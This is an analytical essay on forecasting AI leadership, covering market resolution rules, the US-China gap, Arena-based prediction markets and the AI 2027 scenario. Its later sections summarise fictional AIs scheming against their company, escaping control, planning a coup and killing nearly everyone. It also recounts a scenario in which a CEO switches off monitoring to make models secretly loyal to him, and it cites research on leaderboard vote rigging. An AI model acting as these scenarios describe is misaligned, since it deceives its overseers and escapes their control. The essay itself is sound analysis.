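*Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) drew 136 forecasters, who put the chance at 83%. The question resolved Yes in May 2024, a year after opening. The forecasters were right to expect a serious Chinese competitor, but this is little evidence of how well they can predict which country will win.

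### Which country a lab belongs to

Forecasting questions use different rules to decide which country built AGI first, so even a forecaster who is certain that Google DeepMind will build it first has to check which country would get the credit.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about training runs relies on a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. RAND tells readers to find American models by filtering for those whose country "is exactly" the United States, and foreign models by filtering for those with no American label. A Google DeepMind model that Epoch labelled both American and British would appear in neither list. The organisers could still decide how to count it, but forecasters would have to guess their decision.

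RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) asked whether a government would announce by the end of July 2026 that an organisation "based in or affiliated with that country" had achieved AGI. Either the British or the American government could have claimed an achievement by Google DeepMind, which has offices in Britain and an American owner.

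Polymarket's rules are stricter. To count as Chinese, a company must have its headquarters in China and also be mainly owned or operating within the Chinese technology industry. Polymarket Explorer also lists obvious candidates such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Under the same test, Google DeepMind would not count as British, since its owner is American. It might not count as American either, unless the judge treated it as part of Alphabet.

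Manifold's "AI revolution" market counts the country where the growth happens as the winner, regardless of who owns the AI company or where its head office is. Singapore could therefore win by using a decisive system built by a London lab.

None of these rules depends on where the computers are. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. A rule based on the company's nationality would count an AGI they trained there as Chinese, though the host country's government could cut off the electricity it runs on.

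Stolen models are harder to classify. If Chinese agents copied an American AGI, the theft wouldn't count on the RAND training question, because no Chinese organisation would have trained the model. On the government question, an official Chinese claim to have achieved AGI would have been enough, whatever the system's origin. Polymarket asks who "owns" the model, which is hard to answer if the model is stolen.

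Openly released models raise a similar problem. An American company might download a Chinese model and train it further until it reached AGI. Under the rules based on organisations, the American company would probably get the credit, even if most of the work was Chinese. If the first AGI were itself free to download, the country that built it would count as first but have hardly any lead.

### How far behind China is

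Fewer people would give the United States an 80% or higher chance of being first if the leaderboards were the only evidence. On Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In May 2023, the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index. With a 300-point gap, voters should prefer the stronger model about 85% of the time. By March 2026, China had nearly closed the gap.

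Arena votes measure which answers people like, and a model can please its users without being good at AI research. Estimates of the lead in months are more useful. Anthropic puts the best American systems "at least several months" ahead, though it says such estimates are uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute found two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be 4 to 7 months behind, but tested them only on cyber tasks.

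Chinese companies sometimes claim to be closer. In July 2026, Alibaba called its new Qwen3.8 "second only" to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Feng, 2026). Even if that's true, Qwen3.8 could be a month behind or a year behind.

Comparisons of released models can also understate the American lead. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, warned at the Beijing summit that the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed and China's open releases make its developers feel better than they should. ChinaTalk translated his talk in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, so a ranking of public models would have missed it. Anthropic says Chinese labs now keep their best models private too, so estimates of Chinese progress may soon have the same problem.

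The gap in computing power is much wider. Lin told the summit that the United States may have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, which would give it 91% to 99% of the two countries' combined total. Anthropic cites a study that puts the ratio at about 11, or 92% to 8%, but only if the United States tightens its restrictions on what China can buy or use.

Anthropic also cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast covers only new chips from these two companies, so it leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips and the chips China imports. Huawei's output could also grow while this percentage falls. If Nvidia's output tripled and Huawei's grew by 50%, the percentage would drop from 4% to 2%.

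A Metaculus forecast suggests a much smaller difference, but it looks out of date. Forecasters estimated how much more computing the largest model from a non-authoritarian country will have used than the largest from an authoritarian one, as of January 2030, in a question shown beside *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024). The median of 24 forecasts was 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would mean near parity in 2030, since it is only about a twentieth of what Grok 4 had already used by 2025.

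### Reasons to favour each side

The case for the United States rests mainly on chips and money. Larger training runs have produced better models for more than a decade, and China can't yet make enough advanced chips or the memory they need. Some people expect this shortage to push Chinese labs towards cleverer methods. Anthropic replies that finding these methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments, and a company with more chips can run more of them. As AI takes over more of the research, having more chips should increasingly help a company find better methods.

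Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones and is lobbying for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this argument. But Lin described the same problem from the Chinese side. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of computing power into next-generation research, while his own team uses most of its computing power to serve existing customers. Money widens the gap, as Yao noted that businesses in the United States are more willing to pay for AI and that many Chinese teams go abroad to find customers.

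Yao considers electricity and infrastructure strong advantages for China and thinks the country has an enormous number of talented researchers. Lin added that a team short of chips has to make its software and hardware work well together, while a rich team has little reason to. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese developers were matching frontier performance and that American export controls didn't appear to be slowing them down.

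Chinese labs can also get around the shortage. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese labs can legally rent computers abroad, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fake accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

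Most of these advantages help China follow closely rather than finish first. Yao said that Chinese teams can work out a proven method within months but are reluctant to attempt something nobody has shown to be possible, such as a model that keeps learning after its training. A lab that copies each American model six months later will also build AGI six months later. To overtake, it would have to steal a model that was nearly AGI and complete it faster than its makers, or benefit from a pause in American development. More time before AGI would also help, since China could build its own chip industry.

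China may not be trying to build AGI first. Chan (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve industry and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic. Chinese companies' priorities can also differ from the government's. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot, told the Beijing summit that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

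The odds should depend most on how much computing power China can make for itself. If Huawei reached 20% of Nvidia's output instead of falling to 2%, the main argument that the United States will be first would be much weaker. It would also be strong evidence for China if a Chinese lab were first to develop an important new method, because that would contradict Yao's account of what China lacks. A drop in China's lag from seven months to four would be weaker evidence about who will be first, since a country can keep narrowing the gap without overtaking.

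It would also help to know how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. If American companies blocked it and the lag grew from six to 18 months, Anthropic's explanation would look right. If the lag stayed at six months, Chinese labs would have to be more capable than Anthropic thinks.

### If China arrives months later

As with companies, the length of the lead matters more for dominance than who is first. Suppose a forecaster expects the United States to reach AGI about six months before China. She might see a 90% chance that the United States is first, but only a 10% chance that it leads by more than a year.

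Suppose she thinks dominance requires a lead of more than a year, and that the United States would have a 50% chance of turning such a lead into dominance. Then her probability of American dominance is 5%, and her probability that the United States is first but doesn't dominate is 85%.

Now suppose she reads that the lead has grown by a year and expects 18 months instead of six, with the same uncertainty. Her estimate of the chance that the United States is first rises from 90% to nearly 100%. Her estimate for a lead longer than a year rises from 10% to 90%, and for American dominance from 5% to 45%. A prediction market on which country is first would hardly move, even though her estimate for American dominance had risen ninefold.

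Whether a year is the right threshold depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasted 28.1 months, the Metaculus median, a six-month lead would cover about a fifth of it. Anthropic wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would cover 43% to 85% of it.

Theft could end a long lead early. If China copied the American system in half of the futures in which the United States would otherwise have dominated, the forecaster's original 5% estimate for American dominance would fall to 2.5%. Her 90% estimate for the United States being first would stay the same.

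A country also has to use the technology to benefit from it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the United States is wrong to treat AGI as a finish line and should prepare for a long effort to spread AI through its economy. Anthropic, which wants a large American lead, also rejects the finish-line view. It warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security forces, in which case the United States could reach AGI first and still lose much of its advantage.

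## Markets on which company has the best model

People bet real money on which company has the best AI model on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi. These bets resolve within months, while forecasts of who will build AGI first may take decades. By August 2025, traders were exchanging about $20 million a month in AI contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025). These traders have better incentives than forecasters on Metaculus or Manifold, but their bets depend only on which company holds the top place on a public leaderboard at noon on one day.

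### From question to payout

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* gives the terms of Polymarket's contract for October 2025. The contract had 23 options: 12 named companies, "another company", and ten placeholders such as "Company A", which Polymarket can rename if a new contender appears. Each option had its own Yes and No shares, which work like Manifold's but pay out $1 instead of 1 mana.

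Arena's text leaderboard settles the bet. The rules set the check for noon Eastern Time on 31 October, with a setting called style control switched off. The company whose model had the highest score would win, and a tie would go to the company whose name came first in the alphabet, so Google would beat xAI. If the site was down, the check would be delayed until it came back. Google had the top model, so its Yes shares paid $1 each and the Yes shares for every other company became worthless.

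Only about 9% of the $4.7 million traded was in Google's shares. More than twice as much, $1.1 million, was in Microsoft's, although Microsoft lost. Many of the people trading Microsoft's shares were probably buying "No" at 99 cents or more to earn a small, nearly certain profit, so high trading volume doesn't mean many people expect a company to win.

The rules differ between contracts. Two Polymarket contracts for 31 December 2025 used the leaderboard at noon, but one used it with style control off (Struct, *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31*) and the other with style control on (Accrue, *Which company has top AI model end of December?*), so they could have had different winners.

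The contract for the end of 2026 also orders the models differently. According to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, it uses Arena's rank, breaks ties by unrounded score, and breaks any remaining ties alphabetically. As late as February 2026, a Polymarket contract on the third-best model still used only the score. The change may never affect which company comes first. If Arena ranks one model below another only when the gap between their scores exceeds the margin of error, the model with the highest score always ranks first or ties for first, and it wins any tie-break on score. Contracts on second or third place are more likely to be affected.

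### How votes become a score

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* how Arena turns users' votes between pairs of anonymous AI models into scores. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one AI model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. It finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. On Arena's chess-like scale, an AI model that is d points ahead of another should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them.

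The gaps between the top models are small. In early July 2026, TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1,509 points, after 7.15 million votes on 369 models. Google's best model had 1,486. By the formula, voters would prefer Fable 5 to Google's model about 53% of the time. The top ten were within roughly 30 points of each other, and TechCentral advises treating such close scores as a statistical tie, though a contract still has to pay out on one company.

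Style control adjusts a model's score for how its answers look. Li and colleagues add an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists to the calculation, which estimates how much each feature affects votes by itself. Length had the largest effect. The adjusted score is what remains after these effects are removed.

For example, suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 60% of the votes between them only because it writes longer answers. Without style control, it would lead by 70 points, more than twice the spread of the July top ten. Style control would remove that lead. When Li and colleagues first applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment isn't perfect, because a longer answer may also be better.

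### Reading a price as a probability

On 3 January 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google an 83% chance of having the top model at the end of that month. OpenAI was at 13%, Anthropic and "Other" at 2% each, xAI at 1% and Meta below 1% (Mousterou, 2025). These prices add up to slightly more than 101%. A simple correction, dividing each price by the total, lowers Google to about 82%.

The total doesn't usually stay far from 100% for long. If one Yes share in every company cost 95 cents altogether, a trader could buy the full set and be certain of receiving $1. DL News reported on a study that found traders had made almost $40 million in a year from various kinds of mispriced Polymarket bets. A total of 101% can persist because trading costs would absorb the profit.

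One of those costs is the spread, the difference between the prices at which a person can buy and sell. If traders can buy Yes shares in a company for 68 cents and sell them for 64 cents, one who believes the chance is 66% has no reason to do either. The prices then show only that nobody willing to trade puts the chance much outside 64% to 68%. A fee of one cent per share would widen that range to 63% to 69%. Polymarket's fees on these bets have been lower. By June, traders in the end-2026 contract had paid $20 in fees on a volume of $10,000.

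Prices in thinly traded contracts can be meaningless. On 29 July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed Google at 12 cents and OpenAI at 9 cents, but "Company B" and "Company D", two placeholders that nobody had traded, at 50 cents each.

Kalshi's contract for the same date is a better guide, with more than $8.7 million traded by 14 August. That day Anthropic was at 66.2%, OpenAI at 14.5% and xAI at 9.4%, according to the Brazilian sports site Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Traders were evidently considering future releases as well as current rankings. OpenAI was their second favourite, although its best model ranked only 18th on Arena a few days later, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

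Even a busy market can be wrong for a few hours. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some traders misread a ranking site as favouring it, and the price of a bet on Google fell to around 40 cents. Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed the mistake, bet $4,500 on Google and sold at 87 cents. Hindustan Times reports that he made $10,000, but at those prices he would have received about $9,800, a profit of about $5,300. The newspaper doesn't identify the traders' mistake. One easy mistake is to read Arena's default table, which has style control on, when the contract uses the table with it off.

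### How accurate the prices are

One result can't show whether a price was right, since an 83% favourite should lose about one time in six. A year of monthly contracts wouldn't settle it either, because even if every favourite were correctly priced at 83%, the share that won would typically miss 83% by about 11 percentage points through luck.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades across many kinds of contract. In the technology category, shares bought for less than 10 cents lost an average of 21% of the money spent on them, counting every contract equally, while shares bought for 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. A loss of 21% means that a share priced at 5 cents pays out about 4% of the time. The same correction would lower the chance of a Chinese model topping the leaderboard, as priced on Polymarket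 in May, from 8% to about 6%.

The estimate is rough, because the true average loss could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 36%. When the two researchers weighted the technology contracts by the money spent, they couldn't rule out that long shots were fairly priced. Across all of Polymarket, long shots did worse in groups with many options, and best-model contracts belong to such groups.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied how closely prices match outcomes at different times before a contract closes. Le converted prices to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No, and estimated the factor that would make them match the outcomes when multiplied by it. A factor of 1 means that prices were accurate, and a factor above 1 means that they were too close to 50%. For Kalshi prices more than a month before closing, the average factor was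 1.32, compared with 0.99 in the last hour.

Applying a factor of 1.32 to Anthropic's 66.2% in August gives 71%. But the factors for prices more than a month ahead ran from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, which would give 66% to 76%. Le has no separate category for AI. Both studies suggest that favourites are, if anything, slightly more likely to win than their prices imply.

### Influencing the leaderboard

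When models' scores are close, a few votes can change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows that removing a selected 0.003% of votes can be enough. On the July 2026 leaderboard, that fraction would be about 215 votes, though the number needed depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Adding votes can also change the rankings. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks using 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for sites that lack bot protection and other defences. These results show that manipulation is possible, but not that fake votes have ever decided a contract. Castle's *Will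 prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that betting gives outsiders a motive to cheat, because fake activity only has to last until the contract settles.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, criticises Arena for letting some companies test unreleased models privately and choose which scores to publish. If a company tested ten equally good versions and each score had a typical error of 5 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high until further votes corrected it. On 21 August 2026, Anthropic led the nearest model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, by only 10 points. In *Our response*, Arena rejects one of the criticisms as unsupported by evidence and explains that it shows the best models to users more often, whoever made them.

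Disputes over wording seem less likely here than in other markets, because a bet on Arena's table leaves less to interpret, provided traders know which version of the table counts. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a dispute over whether Cardi B performed in a Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi interpreted its own terms more conservatively.

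### Keeping first place for a year

A company that dominated AI would presumably stay in first place for a long time. If a leader had an 83% chance of keeping first place each month, independently of the other months, its chance of keeping it every month for a year would be 0.83¹², or about 11%. It would more likely than not lose the lead within four months.

The months aren't independent, because a company that leads because it has more chips or better researchers will probably still have them next month. In the extreme case, 83% could be the chance that the leader has an advantage nobody can overcome that year, and its chance of leading in every month would then also be 83%.

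Recent years have been much closer to the first case. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If the risk of losing the lead is the same every week, a seven-week median means a leader has a 65% chance of keeping the lead for a month and a 0.6% chance of keeping it for a year.

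Part of the gap between 65% and 83% comes from what each figure measures. A monthly contract depends on which company is first at a single moment, so a company can lose first place on the 10th, regain it on the 25th and still win. The index uses test results, while Arena uses people's votes for the answers they prefer. Anthropic was first on Arena in early July and late August 2026, and in July it held all top five places, so a company can stay ahead with voters for a while.

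The frequent changes in first place are good evidence that no company had a secure lead in its public models during those years, but the lead could still have passed among only two or three companies. First place also doesn't automatically bring economic power. ChatGPT had a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Lance!, but three months later Kalshi traders gave OpenAI less than a quarter of Anthropic's chance of having the best model at the end of the year.

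### Models that never reach the leaderboard

The best objection to using this record is that a company might gain a lasting lead that no public ranking would show. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone in June 2026 but restricted its more sensitive Mythos 5 to approved organisations, and in August Kalshi traders put the chance of a public release of Mythos before 2027 at only about 17%. OpenAI has kept GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

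A company could also time its releases to hide how far ahead it is. It might finish every model six months before its rivals could match it, but publish one only after a rival had overtaken its last release. The top spot on public leaderboards would keep switching between companies, even though this company was always six months ahead. If it used its unreleased models to double the speed of its research during those six months, it would gain another six months of progress without changing its position on any leaderboard.

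Secrecy hides a lead only if some companies hold back their models longer than others. If they all waited six months before releasing a model, the leaderboard would show the true order, six months late. Secrecy is therefore a reason to distrust the public record, but it isn't evidence that a hidden lead exists.

Changes in which company has the best model are weaker evidence against dominance if a future winner would often look like an ordinary competitor at this stage. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that one company will dominate. She is certain that the public lead will keep changing hands if no company is going to dominate. If one is, she thinks there is still a 50% chance of this, because the winner's advantage may be private or may not have formed yet. After seeing 17 changes of leader, she should lower her estimate of dominance to about 2.6%. If she had used 90% instead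 of 50%, she should lower it only to about 4.5%.

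## Leads and dominance in published scenarios

A scenario can describe how a lead based on unreleased models, which public leaderboards can't show, might form and who would end up with the power. In the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain hands its research over to its own AIs during 2027. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027.

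Both endings leave very few people or AIs in charge, but the scenario gives no probability for either. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published estimates for a related event six months later. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) reports guesses of 2% to 20% that a company's chief executive will use AI to become dictator, if no AI takes over first.

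### The leads in *AI 2027*

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the fictional company OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors at the end of 2025. They give no reason for this gap, but they do explain why the leading Chinese company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. The real Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for some months before the release. Six months is also within the range that the UK AI Security Institute later measured on cyber tasks.

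| Date in the scenario | Rival | Distance behind OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other AI companies | 3 to 9 months |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent | About 6 months |
| July 2027 | Other American companies | About 6 months, judging by the models they release |
| August to October 2027 | DeepCent | 2 months |
| November 2027, if the race continues | DeepCent | 3 months |
| December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | DeepCent | None |

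DeepCent catches up after Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. The weights are the numbers that make up the model. The Chinese government also pools the country's researchers and chips in one project. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, while OpenBrain's American rivals, which have not stolen any weights, are selling models close to what OpenBrain had in January. This difference is a large part of why the rest of the story has only two contenders.

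The theft is believable. In an interview that Rodriguez introduces, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, says security experts at major AI companies told him that China could take whatever it really wanted. It is less clear why only China would benefit from poor security. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff share houses with employees of other AI companies, and many of its research secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Its American rivals could learn a lot that way without stealing a model.

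In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the largest two or three AI companies to each use 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5% to 10% in early 2025. Taking OpenAI as the leader for illustration, he gives it 20%, Google's AGI work 16%, China's AGI work 12%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AGI work 6%. In the scenario itself, OpenBrain has 20% in August 2027 and DeepCent has 10%, while American companies together have 70%.

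On these figures, OpenBrain has only 1.25 times as much computing power as the next American company. That could hardly produce a lead of 3 to 9 months by itself, so its lead over its American rivals must come mainly from better methods and from using AI in its research sooner. Computing power explains more of its lead over DeepCent. The White House also has a plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of computing power to 50%.

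### Who holds power at the end

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its new model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it, and the story branches depending on the result.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials, while a Chinese AI with its own hidden goals gains a similar role in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

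Consensus-1 is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but no company or country controls it. OpenBrain was ahead until the end but gained nothing from its lead. Someone certain of this ending should assign zero probability to any company or country dominating.

In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer but less capable models, so its lead shrinks. To protect the remaining lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share rises to 50%. Even so, DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's by December. A new committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, controls the AIs.

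In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain's AI becomes superintelligent in April 2028 and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, which doesn't care about China. Around 2030, the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by the United States.

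In the slowdown ending, a state dominates, and possibly a small group within it. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that the committee shares its power with Congress and then with the public, and also plausible that it keeps that power indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, write that *AI 2027* ended in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". That description fits the slowdown ending only if the committee keeps its power.

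The two 6–4 votes don't indicate how likely each ending is. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They evidently found the race ending more plausible, but they don't say by how much.

### How a lead grows

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure AI's effect on research with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. If AI multiplies the leader's research speed by *m*, a lead of *L* months equals *m* × *L* months of progress without AI.

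OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. In 2027 it rises from 3 in January to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. A three-month lead would therefore equal 4.5 months of ordinary progress in early 2026 and 150 months, or more than 12 years, in September 2027.

The formula overstates the gap while the multiplier is rising, because the leader did some of the work at a lower speed. Adding up the leader's multipliers over the months of its lead gives a better estimate. The last column of this table shows this sum, assuming each multiplier holds until the next one begins.

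| End of month, 2027 | Multiplier | Three-month lead by the formula | Three-month lead, added month by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 12 months | 10 months |
| June | 10 | 30 months | 18 months |
| August | 25 | 75 months | 45 months |
| September | 50 | 150 months | 85 months |

The correction is larger for a longer lead. For a rival nine months behind at the end of August, the formula gives 225 months, while adding up the multipliers gives about 65.

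A lead can also get shorter in time while representing more progress. In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, a gap equal to nine months of progress at the ordinary pace. At the start of August 2027 it is only two months behind, but OpenBrain has worked ten times as fast during those two months, so the gap equals 20 months of ordinary progress.

These figures cover only algorithms, to which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up until later in the scenario. They estimate that a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast. On that basis, DeepCent is about 10 months of ordinary progress behind in August instead of 20.

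### When rivals speed up or steal

The gap grows as the formula describes if a rival has to build an equally good AI before it speeds up. If the rival can buy access to the leader's AI from the first day, both speed up together. A gap of six months of ordinary progress then stays that size, but at four times the old speed the rival can cover it in a month and a half.

OpenBrain therefore gains a lot from secrecy. It keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and, from July 2027, sells only a weaker version of Agent-3. A company that needed the revenue, or feared losing customers to a rival's better product, would find this much harder. A lead that grows this way also depends on investors who will pay for years of research without seeing the best results on sale.

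The scenario's figures also give a rough idea of how much the theft helps DeepCent. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, the gap at the start of August 2027 would be 35 months of ordinary progress, the sum of OpenBrain's multipliers from February to July. Suppose instead that the theft closes the gap completely at the start of February, and DeepCent then works at half OpenBrain's pace, as it does in the scenario because it has less computing power. By August DeepCent has done half of those 35 months' work, so the gap is 17.5 months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain would make that much progress in 1.75 months at its July speed, close to the two-month lag in the scenario.

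On these assumptions, a successful theft halves the gap within six months but doesn't prevent it from growing again. In August, DeepCent's multiplier is 10 against OpenBrain's 25, so DeepCent falls behind by another 15 months of ordinary progress each month. To keep up, it would have to steal repeatedly or obtain more chips.

More chips can also rebuild a lost lead, though slowly. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain and DeepCent are level in December 2027, when OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. By February, OpenBrain's research is running at 200 times the ordinary pace and DeepCent's at 150 times. OpenBrain's research is only a third faster than DeepCent's, even though American cyberattacks are also holding DeepCent back. If the two started level and kept those speeds for a month, OpenBrain would gain a lead of 50 months of ordinary progress, or about a week at its own pace.

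### Where the formula breaks down

For the last quarter of 2027, Dean gives an average multiplier of 2,000. By the formula, a one-month lead would then equal 167 years of ordinary progress. But research can't continue at that rate for long if it runs into diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a line of research that people would exhaust in 5 to 10 years. AIs working 100 times as fast would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days, and at 2,000 times as fast, in one or two days.

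A rival one month behind would reach the same limit one month later. The leader could pull further ahead only by finding a new line of research, so it might have just that month to use its advantage. Dean calls his estimates of how companies will use their computing power "exploratory and uncertain". The multipliers for late 2027 also depend on all the earlier events in the scenario.

Robot production grows more slowly than software improves. In the race ending, the robot factories would double their output in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and somewhat faster with help from the human economy. When output doubles every year, a country that starts two months earlier is only about 12% ahead in robots, though its software might be years ahead by the measure above. A two-month lead is therefore far more likely to be decisive if software alone can win, for instance by disabling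 the other side's weapons through hacking. American officials in the scenario worry about this, fearing that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

### A most likely year and an unlikely story

*AI 2027* depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which readers often take as a prediction. The team has since added a note that 2027 was their mode (the single most likely year) when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding, for example, was 2030. In July 2025 the team revised its model of when this would happen, which made the median a year and a half later.

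A forecast's mode can come years before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 49% over later years. Her median is 2030. Her mode, or most likely year, is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 85% chance that the event won't happen that year.

Scenario writers have a practical reason to describe the mode, the most likely course of events, rather than the median. A median is the middle value of a single quantity, such as a date, and a set of possible stories has no middle value. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, each continuing from the last, then discarded it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

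Choosing the most likely next step every time can produce a very unusual scenario. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads in a row. That sequence has a probability of only 0.6%, and it contains no tails, while ten tosses would contain four on average.

Something similar may explain why OpenBrain is always in front. If the leader is more likely than not to keep first place each month, a writer who chooses the most likely outcome each month will never have it lose the lead, even if its chance of leading for two years straight is small. This method would make a single front-runner look more certain than the writer believes it is.

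Detail also makes a story easier to picture, but each added detail can only lower the story's probability. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, have a combined chance of about 11%. The ending could still be likely, since many other stories could lead to it. Showing that China probably won't steal Agent-2 in February 2027 therefore barely changes the probability that one actor will dominate.

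The uncertainty about the speed of AI progress matters more. AI 2027 estimates that the progress it describes over the course of 2027, from roughly the level of a research engineer to far above all humans, could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A six-month lead would be a tenth as long as a five-year transition but more than twice as long as a ten-week one. A reader could therefore accept nearly everything else in the scenario and still think that a six-month lead would not decide the outcome.

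### The chance of a chief executive becoming dictator

In both endings of "AI 2027", the chief executive of OpenBrain fails to become dictator. The AI Futures Project points out that in one ending the AIs escape everyone's control, and in the other he is only one member of the Oversight Committee. Kastner wrote his scenario to show how a chief executive might succeed.

The scenario begins in July 2027, when OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. He asks it whether it could make the company's AIs secretly loyal to him, and it replies that it could if some of the monitoring were switched off. He then tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he needs. In August, copies of Agent-3 retrain the other models.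 By the time the government sets up its oversight committee, the AI it relies on is working for him.

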